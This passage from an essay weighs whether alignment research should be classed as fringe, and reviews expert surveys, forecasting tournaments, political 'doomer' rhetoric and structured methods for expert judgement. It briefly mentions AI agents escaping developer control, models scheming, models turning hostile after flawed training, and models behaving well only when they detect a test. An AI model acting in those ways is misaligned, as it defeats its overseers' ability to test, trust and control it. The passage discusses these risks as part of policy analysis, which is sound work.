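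A formal classification can also outlast the evidence for it. If a committee had labeled alignment research fringe in 2015, when most academics ignored it, the label might still be affecting the field's funding. Committees could set an expiry date for each classification. In AI that date would have to be soon, because the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe doubled between AI Impacts' last two surveys.

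### The case against classifying

Machine-learning researchers know how to build models, but this doesn't make them good at predicting how models will affect society. For example, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the same chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098. The questions differ, but not in a way that obviously explains a 56-year gap, and AI Impacts says the reason for the gap isn't clear.

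Specialist forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to treat either group's estimates of extinction risk as settled knowledge, though it doesn't mean that those estimates are wrong.

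Defenders of classification can correctly point out that alignment researchers have no proven skill at forecasting either, which limits what both groups can claim. Machine-learning researchers are still the right people to judge whether an experiment on a model was sound, but they have much less authority to declare a whole field's concerns unfounded.

Many of the judges also work for companies with a stake in the answer. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI. A company could also gain from warnings that make its products sound powerful. University researchers, who made up most of the respondents in that survey, could judge instead, but they compete with alignment researchers for students and often lack access to the newest models. A mixed panel that disclosed its members' interests would be better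 than either group alone.

A further problem is that extending the scheme to the marshy ground would be "a more difficult task", according to Collins and colleagues. Much of alignment research is in that area or already in the mainstream. Defenders could reply that the scheme correctly counted quantum foundations as mainstream, so its mistakes in the marshy ground may be harmless. That reply supports using the scheme only to include research, not to exclude it.

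The most serious objection is the harm that could result from wrongly excluding the field. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone, and that ignoring alignment research would raise this to 1.1 per cent. With about eight billion people, the extra 0.1 percentage points means eight million more expected deaths. The harm from a wrong exclusion could therefore far outweigh the cost of the research.

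The same arithmetic would support any claim if the number of supposed victims were large enough. Weinel's kiwi-fruit campaigner could say that the fruit will kill everyone and demand money because there is a tiny chance that this is true. An official needs some reason to take a danger seriously before doing the calculation. In this case she has one, because many specialists take the danger seriously and there is evidence for parts of the claim. That is a good reason to pay for research, but it doesn't settle whether to halt AI development, which would have serious drawbacks if the danger turned out to be small.

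On balance, mainstream machine learning shouldn't use these criteria to classify alignment research as a whole. The surveys don't show a consensus against the field, its strands differ too much to share one classification, and the criteria work least well on the kind of research that makes up most of it. They remain useful for narrower tasks, such as checking whether a new institute answers its critics before inviting it to advise a government.

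### How officials and executives use labels

A formal classification might be drawn into policy disputes like the one over SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature considered in 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that such regulation rested on an "illusion" of existential risk promoted by "a handful of delusional think-tanks", and that the vast majority of researchers dismissed the idea. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill.

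There was already evidence against LeCun's claim about the mainstream. According to Scientific American, half the respondents in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 per cent or more. Even allowing for a biased sample, this is hard to reconcile with near-unanimous dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but gave a different reason, that it regulated models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

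David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that some people had predicted one model would rapidly improve itself and leave the others behind, but the leading companies were still close together. That counts against a particular forecast, but by using the label "Doomer", Sacks extended the failure to everyone who was worried about AI. In October, while the administration was opposing state AI laws, he accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to get regulation that suited it.

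Huang's complaint in January 2026 was also about policy. He said such talk didn't help governments and questioned the motives of companies that asked for more regulation, though a slowdown would also affect his own company, which sells chips.

The effect of the label "doomer" seems to change with the news. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, says that the "doomers" appeared to be losing the argument for most of two years, until OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, similar disclosures by other companies, and Coxon's resignation. The article's best answer to whether AI will kill us all is "probably not", though with odds that are still worrying. Its writers don't sound like doomers, but many people with the same view would be called that.

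Academics also use dismissive labels. Transformer quotes David Krueger's remark that some established researchers placed LessWrong's users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most confident. He was referring partly to unsupported claims on the forum, so the insult had some basis. But an official can't use it to judge an experiment by someone who posts there.

These labels all group experimenters, theorists and campaigners together, and nobody who used them had to state a criterion. Defenders of classification can fairly say that a published profile would be an improvement. But a minister who wants to reject a bill would probably quote the word "fringe" and leave out the disputed marks and the warning that fringe work may be true.

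### Better ways to use expert judgement

Officials could judge claims one at a time. Another laboratory can test within days the claim that training on flawed code can make a model hostile. The claim that AI agents will escape from their developers' control is partly documented. No present experiment can settle the forecast that AI will kill everyone within ten years. An official could accept the first claim, ask how often agents escape, and treat the forecast as a disputed judgement, even if the same person made all three claims.

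This takes more time than classifying a field, and someone has to do the technical work. It also leaves the official with separate findings to combine. A government could share the work by commissioning a report on the whole subject.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February, is the main example. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations supported it. The report summarised the evidence without recommending particular policies, much as Collins and Evans wanted their committee of Owls to do. It said that current systems lacked the abilities needed for the worst loss-of-control outcomes but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagreed about how likely those outcomes were.

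Critics may doubt the chair's neutrality, because Bengio has strong public views. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". Recording where other experts disagree with him is a partial safeguard. A yearly report also dates quickly, and this one appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used a more structured procedure called the Delphi method. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the 272 experts rated 24 risks, read one another's reasoning and then revised their ratings, over three rounds in late 2025. They gave their ratings anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague.

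The panel judged 18 of the 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina exceeded $100 billion in losses in 2005. The experts also disagreed about priorities. Only 27 per cent put weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, among their top three concerns.

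Forecasting projects can add a record of who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public for specific predictions and their reasons, then scores the predictions later. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters expected governments to restrict a dangerous model soon, because Anthropic had already withheld one voluntarily. Others thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. An official can learn more from these reasons than from an average of the two groups' dates. However, nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true, and scores on short-term questions are only indirect evidence about extinction.

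Opponents could also work together, as believers and sceptics did in the Transparent Psi Project. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. They expected the answer to one of their best questions to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

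The two groups' forecasts were closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would seriously harm humanity in that time, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which matters for policy because a danger centuries away leaves more time to prepare.

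A joint experiment should work better on a narrower question, such as whether models scheme or researchers read too much into their behaviour. Both sides could agree in advance on the tasks, on what would count as scheming and on how often a model would have to do it. Judges could score the transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. Researchers can run a model thousands of times in a few days, so the experiment would be much quicker than the Transparent Psi Project.

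The companies would have to give both sides the same access and let them publish whatever they found. The two sides would also have to agree on how to tell whether a model had detected the test, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave differently in ordinary use.
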